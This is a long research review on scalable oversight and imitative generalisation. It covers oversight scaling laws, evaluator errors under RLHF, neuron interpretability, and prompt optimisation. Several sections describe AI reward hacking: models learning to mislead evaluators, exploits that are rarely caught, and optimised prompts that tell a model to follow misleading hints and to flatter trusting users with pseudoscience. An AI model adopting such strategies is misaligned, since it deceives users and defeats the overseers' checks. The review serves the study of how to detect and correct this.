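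This is the most direct evidence that an extra level can reduce errors instead of adding them. However, the second-level checker measured the rise from 0.85 to 0.96, so the figure would not show any mistakes that both models made. Proofs are also unusually easy to judge because each step either follows or doesn't. In the last rounds of training, automatic checks replaced human labels entirely. This makes the method cheaper, but less like the version in which people judge some of the work.

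The least encouraging figures come from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025). *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* studies chains in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The researchers rated models of different ability, on a scale like the one used in chess, in four contests between an overseer and an opponent. They then used the ratings to calculate how often such a chain would succeed if the final model were 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

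| Contest | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fell further with larger gaps. Chess ratings suggest why splitting a large gap into small steps doesn't always help. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. With a gap of 200 points, the weaker player can expect about 24%, but the chance of winning two such games is only about 6%. Extra levels of oversight help only if the overseer's role is enough of an advantage, which is the assumption that checking work is easier than doing it.

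These contests are harsher than ordinary reward modelling in one way, because the overseer either wins or loses. A reward model can learn from many imperfect comparisons, and an evaluator who catches cheating 10% of the time still discourages it somewhat. But we shouldn't apply the debate result to code review, where the same gap in ability left the overseer with about a one in ten chance of winning.

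### Training against the evaluator and the assistant

Training pushes the model towards any mistake that raises its score, but so far we have treated mistakes as if they happened regardless of what the model in training does.

The best-known experiment on this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Evaluators made more errors after a model had trained on feedback. The evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer and no assistant. In 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. After correcting the bugs in one experiment, they did not find evidence for the original claim.

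The study's figures are therefore weak evidence about how strong the effect is in normal training. The mechanism remains plausible, and *Machine Bullshit* found an increase in empty rhetoric and misleading statements, which gives it some support. We can't tell from either study whether a good assistant would have prevented the problem.

An assistant helps most when it catches flaws the evaluator misses. Suppose each of them misses 20% of flaws. Together they miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same flaws.

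Even the 4% miss rate would rise during training. Suppose a model produces 1,000 flawed results, of which the evaluator and the assistant catch 960. Training then removes 95% of the kind they catch, so 48 of those remain, along with all 40 of the kind they miss. They now miss 40 of the 88 remaining flaws, or 45%, although neither has become worse at catching them. The model makes far fewer mistakes overall, but if the undetected flaws make results look better than honest work, training will also make those flaws more common.

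A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argued that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching cheats. In training, whether that chance is enough depends on the rewards. If a successful cheat gains one point and the evaluator catches it 20% of the time, the penalty has to exceed four points for cheating to lose points on average (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). If the evaluator catches it 1% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 99 points. A model that tries thousands of approaches can settle on the cheats that the evaluator is least likely to catch, so the average detection rate is a poor guide to whether the penalty is large enough.

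Even a highly capable assistant can have such weaknesses. Leike gives the example of Go programs that play better than any person but lose to simple exploits. He also expects that models will at some point learn to fool human evaluators. He proposes to keep collecting judgements on the model's current behaviour, including after release, and to update the reward model as that behaviour changes. He warns that the behaviour might change too fast for the reward model to keep up.

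New judgements fix only the exploits that someone notices, so it matters whether the assistant shares the blind spots of the model in training. If the two are copies of one network, as Leike and colleagues suggest they could be, they have learned from the same data and are likely to overlook many of the same things. An assistant built separately might miss fewer of the model's mistakes, although it could still share errors common in the text both learned from.

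Developers could test for shared blind spots by having a separately trained model or a patient human expert choose flaws to plant after training instead of before it. They could then compare how many of these flaws the usual assistant and a different assistant find. A large difference would reveal flaws that the usual assistant misses and the other can see, but the comparison would not reveal flaws that both miss.

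## Can a model's knowledge be put in a form people can read and weigh?

Imitative generalisation needs a background hypothesis, z, that can hold whatever a neural network could learn from the data, that people can understand, and that a computer can search for. Finding a form for z that meets all three requirements is the core difficulty, according to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Researchers have suggested that z could be a text short enough to read, a library that people consult with AI help, or a neural network with notes on what its parts do. As z grows, judging its plausibility gets harder much faster than using it to make predictions.

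### A few pages of text

A few pages of text can work well for knowledge that people already put into words, such as the assumptions behind a forecast, but they work badly for perception. Barnes thinks that explaining in words how to recognise a dog breed is probably much harder than showing someone a few examples. Labellers who look for listed features may also do worse than people who rely on quick, unconscious recognition. Diagrams would help with dogs, since human eyesight is well adapted to such tasks. It is much less clear what would help a person follow instructions about how proteins fold.

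Barnes imagines a blind labeller to show how much the reader's own eyesight contributes. For this labeller, the text would have to explain how to find edges from the brightness of individual pixels, then shapes from edges, and eventually ears and tails. If one edge detector multiplies 147 numbers at each of 12,544 positions in a photo, doing its work by hand would take about 1.8 million multiplications, or 107 days of nonstop work at five seconds each. A network uses many such detectors, and finding edges is only the first step.

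### A library that nobody reads in full

Christiano originally proposed letting z grow to the size of a library. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to answering each question after a few hours with Wikipedia. The answers would be better than anyone could give from memory, but they would still depend on human judgement.

A trillion words would take one person about 7,600 years to read at 250 words a minute, so another model would produce whichever piece someone asked for. In the simplest version, the model receives a number, i, and returns the ith word of the library. Christiano doubted that such flat text would work and preferred a tree, in which each complex item leads to slightly simpler ones until a person can read the result. If every item leads to ten others, a reader can reach any of a trillion passages at the bottom in twelve steps, and the model only has to unpack one step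 at a time.

Amplification or debate would help people find the relevant passages. Two models might assume the library is true, argue about what to predict for a photo, and quote the few passages that matter. Someone labelling a husky needs the entries on large, fluffy dogs, not those on greyhounds.

This makes z usable, but people must then rely on the helper. Barnes notes that the helper must be aligned, as well as able to read z and pick out the relevant parts. The search would also produce a compact set of numbers instead of a readable text. The model would generate the library from these numbers, so people would see only the passages they requested.

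Christiano had moved away from the library about a year after proposing it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes a comment in which he said z would have to reflect something more like the structure of the network that developers would otherwise train directly on the data. He no longer expected a separate model to output everything that network knew. In April 2022, Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who introduced debate, also thought z would probably end up as a network's weights, or a simplified copy that preserves their structure.

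### A network with labelled parts

Barnes had already described a version of this, in which z is a network with annotations on its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A neuron is a unit that computes a single number from its inputs, and it fires when that number is far from zero.

A labeller runs the network on a photo and looks at which parts fire. If the parts marked "fluffy coat", "pointy ears" and "tail" all fire, the dog may well be a husky. The same information can help answer other questions about the photo.

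Some parts can remain black boxes. The blind labeller needs to know that a circuit detects floppy ears, but not how. The text can also be much shorter, because the weights hold the detail. The search can start from a network that has already learned useful features from D.

However, the annotations have to be true, and people may not be able to tell from the data whether they are. If every husky in D stands on snow, calling the snow detector a husky detector doesn't make the labellers' predictions worse. Barnes relies on the human prior to catch this mistake. If people see that a snow detector activates the husky detector with no input from ears, tail or coat, they can reject the arrangement as implausible.

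A subtler false label, such as "fluffy coat detector" for the snow detector, would pass this check because the wiring would look sensible. People would have to test the label on other photos, and would find that the detector doesn't fire at fluffy dogs on grass but does fire at an empty ski slope. They can run this test because they know what a fluffy coat looks like.

Using an annotated network also weakens the part of the score that measures fit to D. Labellers can match the network's accuracy by reading only its final output, however bad the other annotations are. A network with only its output labelled is in effect the rival hypothesis that worries Barnes, an instruction to copy a black box.

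Hiding the final output from the labellers would partly restore the test. They would have to combine the readings for ears, tail and coat themselves, and misleading labels would lower the score wherever D contained counterexamples. But people would probably combine the readings less accurately than the network does, so the method would become less competitive.

### Microscope AI

Barnes saw "moderate convergence" between imitative generalisation and microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In microscope AI, developers train a network, examine what it has learned and use those insights to help people do the task, without ever using the network itself to do it.

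According to Barnes, this has two safety advantages. Developers don't have to release anything that resembles an agent. They can also inspect each piece of knowledge before anyone relies on it, so they would not unknowingly use a concept that generalises badly or a part of the network that pursues its own goal.

An early example of such a tool is the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of pictures showing what the important neurons and layers in several image networks respond to. Its makers learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by exploring it. Barnes thought it was too early to say whether such tools let people use everything a network has learned.

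Microscope AI extracts readable knowledge from a trained network, whereas imitative generalisation searches for such knowledge directly. It also saves people from judging every case, because its final network imitates their judgements. Both methods depend on the knowledge having a readable form. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that imitative generalisation may reduce to microscope AI if z has to mirror the network's weights.

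An OpenAI project falls somewhere between the two. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a language model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then isolated the parts that carried out simple, hand-made tasks. These parts often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, with a few connections that were easy to interpret. The long-term aim, according to the forum post announcing the paper, is a fully interpretable model of moderate size. The method favours simple wiring, which makes a network easier to read, but the training doesn't use people's sense of what is plausible.

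### How many neurons can people describe?

Barnes's example assumes that a short note can describe what a neuron does. For years this looked doubtful. A well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, an OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, even by its most generous measure.

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had started that project, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been too pessimistic. He examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes.

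The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise. He describes a neuron that first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this spread to related patterns recursive generalisation. Another neuron detects the Titanic but also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. A one-word annotation would be roughly right for either neuron but would still mislead a labeller in some cases.

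The jump from 1.7% to 90% also compares different models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, reporting that when Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning. Some of this rise may come from a looser standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

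A better test is whether a written description predicts what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in a newer Qwen model and describe them in plain language. Given a description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling apart random text and passages that made the neuron fire.

The researchers also switched off a neuron, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The test resembles the human likelihood because guesses based on the description have to replace some of the neuron's activations, although an AI judge made the guesses instead of a person.

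The 95% figure would be less impressive in ordinary use if the neuron rarely fired. Suppose it fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time on passages of both kinds. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge picks out 95 of the 100 that make the neuron fire, but also 4,995 that don't, so fewer than 2% of its picks are correct.

The descriptions may also work less well on unfamiliar material, which is the same shift as from D to D′. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Descriptions that predict a neuron's behaviour only on familiar text would be least reliable in the cases imitative generalisation is meant to handle.

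In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a model's neurons fire and what the neurons contribute to its output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron they studied makes the word "John" more likely, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John. A useful annotation would therefore have to cover both what makes a neuron fire and how it affects the output.

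They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still read the fact, but only by combining several annotations.

Relying on readable parts can also reduce accuracy. In the companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

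### Turning activity into text

Another approach describes a model's internal state in words instead of interpreting individual neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write these descriptions and a second to reconstruct the internal state from the descriptions alone. More accurate reconstructions earned a higher reward, and the descriptions became more informative during training. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions helped reveal that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated when its output didn't mention it.

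This training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, so the two models could in principle end up with wording that the second model decodes differently from how a person would read it. Imitative generalisation guards against this by having people do the decoding. The descriptions also cover what the model represents at one moment, whereas z has to contain general knowledge that people can apply to new cases.

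Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Turning internal activity into text is going better, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

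Annotating individual neurons looks far more feasible than it did when Barnes proposed it, but accounting for everything a network knows still looks very hard. Nanda's main doubt about Cammarata's work is that nobody can guarantee it gives a complete picture. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even with accurate notes on every neuron, people would still have to judge what the neurons do in combination.

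### Why a large z is hard to weigh

The same problem arises with a library. In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger discussed how people could judge the plausibility of a z they can examine only in small pieces. The most direct reading of the human prior is the probability that every claim in z is true:

Prior(z) = P(claim 1 and claim 2 and … and claim N)

One claim that is certainly false makes this zero. Even a library of very safe claims can get a tiny prior. If z contains 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% likely, the probability that all of them are true is

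0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

But the claims in a library are not independent. If all 1,000 were different wordings of the same fact, they would be true or false together, and the probability that all of them are true would be 0.99. If some of them contradicted each other, it would be zero. So we can infer very little about whether the whole library is true from how likely each claim is.

The difference is large enough to determine the result of the search. On the method's logarithmic scale, 0.99 and 0.00004 are about 10 apart, close to the 11.5 that separated the wolf-like husky from the snow rule. With a million claims, the gap between full dependence and independence would be about 10,000. A mistake about how the claims depend on each other could then outweigh a great deal of data.

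Probability theory has an exact formula for dependent claims:

P(all N claims) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2, given claim 1) × … × P(claim N, given all the others)

The last term requires a person to judge one claim while taking everything else in the library into account, which nobody can do. Irving argues that people support their opinion of a whole book with arguments that each use only a few statements, because they can keep in mind how a few statements connect.

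This would be enough if each claim depended directly on only a few others. A person could then judge the claim about a husky's coat together with those few and ignore the rest of the library.

Irving's objection is based on how generative models produce sentences. These models can represent each sentence as a point in a space where nearby points usually give similar sentences. We can start at "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and move in small steps towards "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". The next sentence might replace "large" with "big", and a later one might say that huskies are closely related to wolves. Each sentence is strongly correlated with its neighbours, but the first and last look independent.

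There is no point along the path where one group of dependent claims stops and another begins. Smaller steps also give each claim more close neighbours, so no small limit on the number of neighbours will hold. An earlier study had moved between sentences in this way, so the objection rests on more than a thought experiment. The intermediate sentences were almost always grammatical and often kept a consistent topic.

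In the same study, the model at one point produced "i can't do it" and then immediately "i can do it". If z contained both as plain statements, z would have a prior of zero.

### Three claims and a four-sided die

A computer cannot always work out the probability of a whole set of claims from people's judgments of every small group within it. Doing so would rely on what Irving called the n-way assumption, that the prior of z follows from the probabilities of all groups of up to n claims. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die that this assumption is not true in general.

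Roll a fair die with faces 1, 2, 3 and 4. Take three claims, each saying that the result is one of two numbers.

| The three claims | Each claim alone | Any two together | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the top row, any two claims leave only the number 1, which also satisfies the third. In the bottom row, {1,2} and {1,3} again leave only 1, but 1 is not in {2,3}. Someone who knew the probability of every claim and every pair could not tell the rows apart. The pairs look independent, since 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Assuming full independence would give a probability of 1/8 that all three claims are true, which is wrong in both rows.

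Judging larger groups of claims doesn't remove the problem. Suppose someone tosses ten fair coins and makes eleven claims: each coin landed heads, and the total number of heads is even. Any ten of these claims have a joint probability of 1/1,024, and so do all eleven, because ten is even. If the last claim is instead that the total is odd, every group of up to ten claims has the same probability as before, but all eleven can't be true together.

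A dishonest debater could exploit this by quoting accurate probabilities for small groups to support a false conclusion about the whole. The other debater can reply by listing three claims in the die example, but a contradiction in a library might involve thousands, and the reply could be too long for a person to follow.

### Ways forward

Irving suggested that the model could attach a probability to each claim and answer follow-up questions about the terms it uses. In a library of 1,000 claims, each given a probability of 99%, about ten would then be expected to be wrong, and one error would no longer reduce the library's prior to zero. The model could also give "I can do it" and "I can't do it" probabilities that add up to one. The problem of dependence would remain, because people would still need to know whether the ten errors are likely to be scattered or to occur together.

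Richard Ngo doubted that people can assign good priors even to simple statements. He also objected that he had no idea, even in theory, how to assign a prior to many large claims at once, because they can interact in arbitrarily complicated ways. Barnes answered that people only have to judge whether a change to z makes it more or less plausible, not calculate its prior. She wasn't sure how much of an obstacle would remain in practice.

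Comparing two versions avoids estimating tiny probabilities, and it suits a search that improves z step by step. But the plausibility of a change can still depend on distant parts of the library. Small biases can also compound. If people overrate each change by 1%, after 1,000 changes they will have overrated the final text by a factor of about 21,000.

Shah proposed stopping debaters from using the n-way assumption when they know it doesn't hold. Failing that, every misleading argument would need a counterargument simple enough for a person to follow. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests classifying the patterns of dependence that make the assumption fail. Researchers could then use interpretability tools to rule out the misleading arguments, or try to prove that these arguments always have short rebuttals.

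The post also considers dropping the scheme to work directly on extracting human insights from a network's weights, but its author was unsure whether to do so. In a comment on the post, Irving saw two routes to safety. One is for estimates based on small groups of claims to come close enough to what the model knows that a safety margin covers the difference. The other is to find a way to make a model act only on knowledge that people can interpret. The margin needed would depend on how claims in real knowledge depend on one another, since in the coin example even exact probabilities for every group of ten claims cannot rule out a contradiction among eleven.

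## Can readable hypotheses be found by search, and do they predict well?

Nobody appears to have published an implementation of imitative generalisation, although Christiano proposed it more than six years ago. A full test would need a readable z, a human prior, a human likelihood, and new cases that differ from the labelled ones. Several experiments include some of these parts, but people don't read the candidate texts during the search in any of them.

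### Guessing the rule behind a few numbers

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) came closest to the method's overall structure. It modelled how people play the Number Game, in which they see a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and rate how likely other numbers are to follow it. After seeing only 16, people think 64 is about 50% likely to follow the rule. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are almost sure that the other powers of two follow it, consider 24 possible and nearly rule out 23.

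The model makes its own predictions in four steps:

1. A language model reads the example numbers and proposes up to 100 rules in plain English, such as "powers of two".
2. A scoring function gives each rule a prior.
3. A language model translates each rule into a short program, which lists the numbers from 1 to 100 that follow the rule. This list determines the likelihood.
4. Each rule gets a weight proportional to its prior times its likelihood. The predicted chance that a new number belongs is the total weight of the rules that include it.

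The likelihood assumes that someone picked the examples at random from the numbers that follow the rule, apart from a small chance, ε, of picking any number up to 100. If a rule covers N numbers, then

P(number | rule) = (1 − ε)/N + ε/100 if the number follows the rule, and ε/100 if it doesn't

Suppose ε is zero. "Powers of two" covers 7 numbers and "even numbers" covers 50, so seeing 16 favours powers of two by about 7 to one. Seeing all four examples raises this to (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to one. But the rule "2, 8, 16 or 64" covers only four numbers and fits the examples better than powers of two by a factor of (7/4)⁴, or about 9.4, so only the prior can reject it. Barnes faced the same problem with the instruction to copy a neural network, which also reproduces the data without explaining it.

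Ellis tried two priors. The first was how probable a language model found the rule's wording. The second turned the wording into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then learned how much each number should count. Learning adjusted these weights to make the following as large as possible, where r is people's average rating of a test number (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) and p is the model's prediction:

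r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p), summed over all the ratings

The model inferred people's prior over rules from their predictions about numbers, rather than from ratings of how plausible they found each rule. This partly avoids Ngo's objection that people are bad at assigning priors. But a prior learned this way can also absorb other errors. If the likelihood is systematically wrong, the prior will shift to compensate.

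With 50 to 100 proposed rules, predictions matched people's ratings very closely using a prior fitted to people, and fairly well using the language model's own prior. The match was much worse when the rules were in Python instead of English, or when the language model proposed them without seeing the examples. An older program-learning system also did worse, even with 10,000 hypotheses. So for simple rules, a language model that has seen the data needs to propose only a few hypotheses.

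These ratings came from only eight people. The Number Game also has no correct answers, so a close match shows that the model resembles people, not that it is accurate. The study also used data from 1,596 people learning 112 logical rules about coloured shapes, where answers can be right or wrong. Ellis reports that fitting the prior to people raised average accuracy on concept-learning tasks, as imitative generalisation would predict.

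The study therefore has readable hypotheses and a human prior, but it uses a program instead of the human likelihood and does not test distribution shift. It also leaves out concepts that depend on perception, such as "dog", so its results provide little evidence about the husky example.

### Revising rules after each experiment

A follow-up, *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), tested a search that improves its hypotheses as data arrive, using a version of the game Zendo. The player sees a scene of coloured blocks that follows a hidden rule, builds seven more scenes and learns whether each one follows the rule. The player then judges whether each of eight test scenes follows the rule, which four of them do.

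The computer player keeps a small pool of rules in English. After each result, a language model rewrites the rules that fit worst and keeps the best ones unchanged. The prior favours rules with fewer words and does not use human judgements. As in the Number Game study, a program checks each rule against the scenes.

| Player | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 4.00 |
| Language model playing directly | 4.60 |
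| People | 5.26 |
| Revised rules that allow exceptions | 5.35 |
| Exact rules proposed from all the data at once, then refined | 6.18 |
| Exact rules revised after each result | 6.55 |

Writing down rules and checking them helped, since a language model without this procedure did worse than people. In a second task, the player had to work out which objects set off a machine. Revising rules after each result solved 7 of 20 tasks perfectly, compared with 3 when rules were proposed all at once and then refined. Language models were good at proposing and revising rules but not consistently better than chance at proposing experiments, which matters less for imitative generalisation because D is already fixed.

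The player that allowed exceptions to its rules was the most humanlike, though not the most accurate. It explained 57% of the variation in people's accuracy across rules and types of scene, while the player with exact rules explained only 10%. People may expect rules to have exceptions even when, as here, they have none.

If so, people would also be slower to reject false hypotheses when they supply the likelihood. Suppose two rules disagree about a scene. On seeing the result, a reader who expects any rule to be right 90% of the time would change the odds between them by a factor of nine, whereas a reader who took the rules as exact would eliminate one. With this caution, people would need more data in a game with exact rules, but it would help with real patterns that have exceptions.

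The test involves a mild distribution shift, because players choose the scenes they build but not the scenes they're tested on. Nothing in the test resembles the move from questions people can check to questions they can't.

### Searching for better instructions

The hypotheses in these games fit in one sentence. Prompt optimisation searches for longer texts, usually the standing instructions that a language model reads before each task. In GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), one model attempts some tasks with the current instructions. A second model, the optimiser, reads the attempts and their scores and rewrites the instructions. The search keeps the versions that work best and repeats the process, without changing the first model's weights.

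Reinforcement learning usually reduces each attempt to a single number. A program that fails to run might score zero, for example, but a language model can also read the error message that explains why. *GEPA* (2025) argues that a language model can learn much more from each attempt by reflecting on it in words, and reports that this can outperform reinforcement learning. The result suggests that searching for text is not always harder than adjusting a network's weights.

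GEPA has a readable z but no human prior. It optimises only something like the fit to the data, measured by how well a model performs with the instructions rather than how well a person predicts with them. It can therefore select instructions that people would find absurd.

Instructions found by search can still contain knowledge about the data. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) used GEPA to write prompts for AI agents that could ask for information through a query channel. For two of the models, the prompts came to include rules that used visible features of the task to predict the information the agents needed, so the agents could make good decisions without asking. Neither the agents nor GEPA saw the label for whether something was unsafe, and the test episodes were separate from those used in the search. Like the guidebook in the husky example, these prompts describe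 in words which visible features predict a hidden fact.

The search can also lower accuracy. When Liu, Xia and colleagues, in *Reflection in the Dark*, started GEPA from a defective prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. They call the search a black box because it doesn't label the reasons for its changes. Their alternative separates guessing what went wrong from rewriting the prompt, and labels each guess.

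Even a successful prompt may be hard to evaluate. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) notes that researchers don't know whether the prompts they find are the best available and often struggle to explain why some work better than others. If people can't see how a prompt helps, they have little basis for judging its plausibility, even though they can read it.

### Instructions that reveal an exploit

In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll wanted to know whether optimised prompts would reveal strategies that people don't want. They built three environments, each with a flaw in the reward that a model could exploit:

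- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions from a test of general knowledge. Half of them contain a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint where there is one and answering correctly otherwise.
- **Targeted Sycophancy** has simulated users with mistaken or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show that some users accept AI advice uncritically and others are sceptical. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users.
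- **Word Chain** asks a model to link words through familiar phrases, as in "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", and then to criticise its own chain. Another model reads this criticism when grading, so admitting flaws can lower the score.

They trained some models with reinforcement learning and optimised prompts for others with GEPA, then compared models that used the exploit about equally often. They checked whether the GEPA prompt described the exploit and whether the written reasoning of the model trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it.

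In all three environments, a large majority of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit, while the reasoning of the models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently.

One optimised prompt for Targeted Sycophancy told the model to check the notes for signs that the user was trusting or sceptical. The model was to debunk the idea if the user consulted professionals or checked facts, and to confirm it, citing things like hidden technology, if the user followed advice without question. Models trained with reinforcement learning only sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe a user's delusion, and very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

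This comparison favours prompts because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose environments with exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning in writing. When a model cheats on a coding task, it usually has to plan, and its written reasoning often reveals the cheating. But in any environment, a person can read the whole prompt in advance, whereas reasoning reveals a strategy only when a relevant case comes up.

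The readable prompts also showed which other behaviours earned reward. In Targeted Sycophancy, they often contained instructions to direct sceptical users to mental health professionals, which matched a grading criterion about suggesting that the user talk to a human. An automatic method shortened the prompts by removing parts that didn't affect the reward, which made the remaining strategy easier to see.

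### What happens when the exploit is deleted

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the unwanted instructions and keep the rest. Scores on the flawed reward generally fell, the models used the exploit less often, and performance on what the researchers wanted generally improved.

A made-up example for Hinted MMLU shows why these can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly by itself, and 500 of 1,000 questions have a misleading hint. (We ignore the few wrong answers that happen to match a hint.)

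| Prompt | Answers that earn the reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to follow hints | 900 | 400 |
| The same prompt without that instruction | 400 | 800 |

The human prior in imitative generalisation could not remove the hint rule. Suppose people who read the rule give each rewarded answer on the 500 hinted questions a probability of 0.95, and people without it give 0.01. The rule then scores about 2,280 higher on the method's logarithmic scale, far more than any reasonable prior could offset. People who have seen the data also shouldn't find the rule implausible, because it correctly describes what the reward favours. They delete it because they don't want the model to follow it, which is a judgement about values rather than truth.

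Deleting the exploit sometimes reduced the behaviour without eliminating it, because other instructions caused it indirectly. In Hinted MMLU, some hints were fake Python scripts that appeared to grade the answer. Telling the model it was "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of the unwanted behaviour could also bring it back without an explicit instruction.

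These leftovers make z harder to judge by reading, because advice about vocabulary looks like a matter of style and its effect appears only when a model acts on it. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could probably spot such instructions, since each search produces just one prompt. Such checking becomes less realistic as z grows to the size of a library.

A prompt may also omit an exploit that the model already uses. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often wrote no criticism of its own work even before optimisation, so optimisation didn't need to add an instruction to hide flaws. The researchers had to change the task to demand criticism more forcefully. Something similar could happen with human labellers, because z only has to contain what changes their predictions. If they already share a mistaken assumption that happens to fit D, z can score highly without stating it.

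### Is finding z harder than training a network?

Christiano's worry about competitiveness has three parts: finding z, training a network to predict people's answers given z, and doing both at once.

Ordinary training uses a gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the error. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* points out that a string of text has no gradient. Replacing "large" with "big" may change nothing, while adding "not" can reverse the meaning. Language models partly make up for this by proposing sensible changes, which is the main reason the first part of Christiano's worry looks less serious than it did in 2020.

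In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three environments, no optimised prompt achieved as much reward as a network trained with reinforcement learning. Either the search missed better prompts, or no prompt can express everything the network learned.

Another of their experiments helps to separate these explanations. They showed the optimiser example responses from a "teacher" model already trained on the task with reinforcement learning. This improved the prompts, even when the examples left out the teacher's reasoning, so the original search had missed better prompts. The examples closed only part of the gap, and either explanation could account for the rest. Biddulph and Carroll suspect that some strategies are hard to put into words, but they also see many untried ways to improve the search, such as training the optimiser itself.

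Using a teacher also means training the network first, so the search for z adds to ordinary training instead of replacing it. Imitative generalisation could still be competitive if the search takes little compute compared with the training and the readable text performs about as well as the network.

The second part of the worry looks easier in one respect, because language models already follow written instructions, so GEPA can test a new prompt without training anything. But a model that follows instructions well doesn't necessarily predict what a *person* would do with them. The line about a grading script made a model copy misleading hints, but it probably wouldn't affect a person taking the test that way. Such instructions might therefore score lower under a human likelihood than they do in GEPA, but no one has tested this.

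These experiments avoided the difficulty of searching for hypotheses while training the networks that use them. The model that used the text stayed fixed during GEPA's search, and programs applied the rules in the two game studies. But in imitative generalisation, the networks that predict people's judgements have to keep learning during the search.

### How length affects the guarantee

A search that tries many texts might find one that fits the labelled cases by luck. *Understanding Prompt Engineering Does Not Require Rethinking Generalization* shows that for short prompts this risk can be small. It uses a language model's probability for each prompt as the prior. The simplest bound of this type says that, except with probability δ,

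error on new cases ≤ error on labelled cases + √((log(1/P(z)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of labelled cases and P(z) is the prior probability of the prompt. The bound holds for every possible prompt at once, so it still holds for a prompt chosen by searching through many. For image classifiers, the paper's bounds were often within a few percentage points of the true error.

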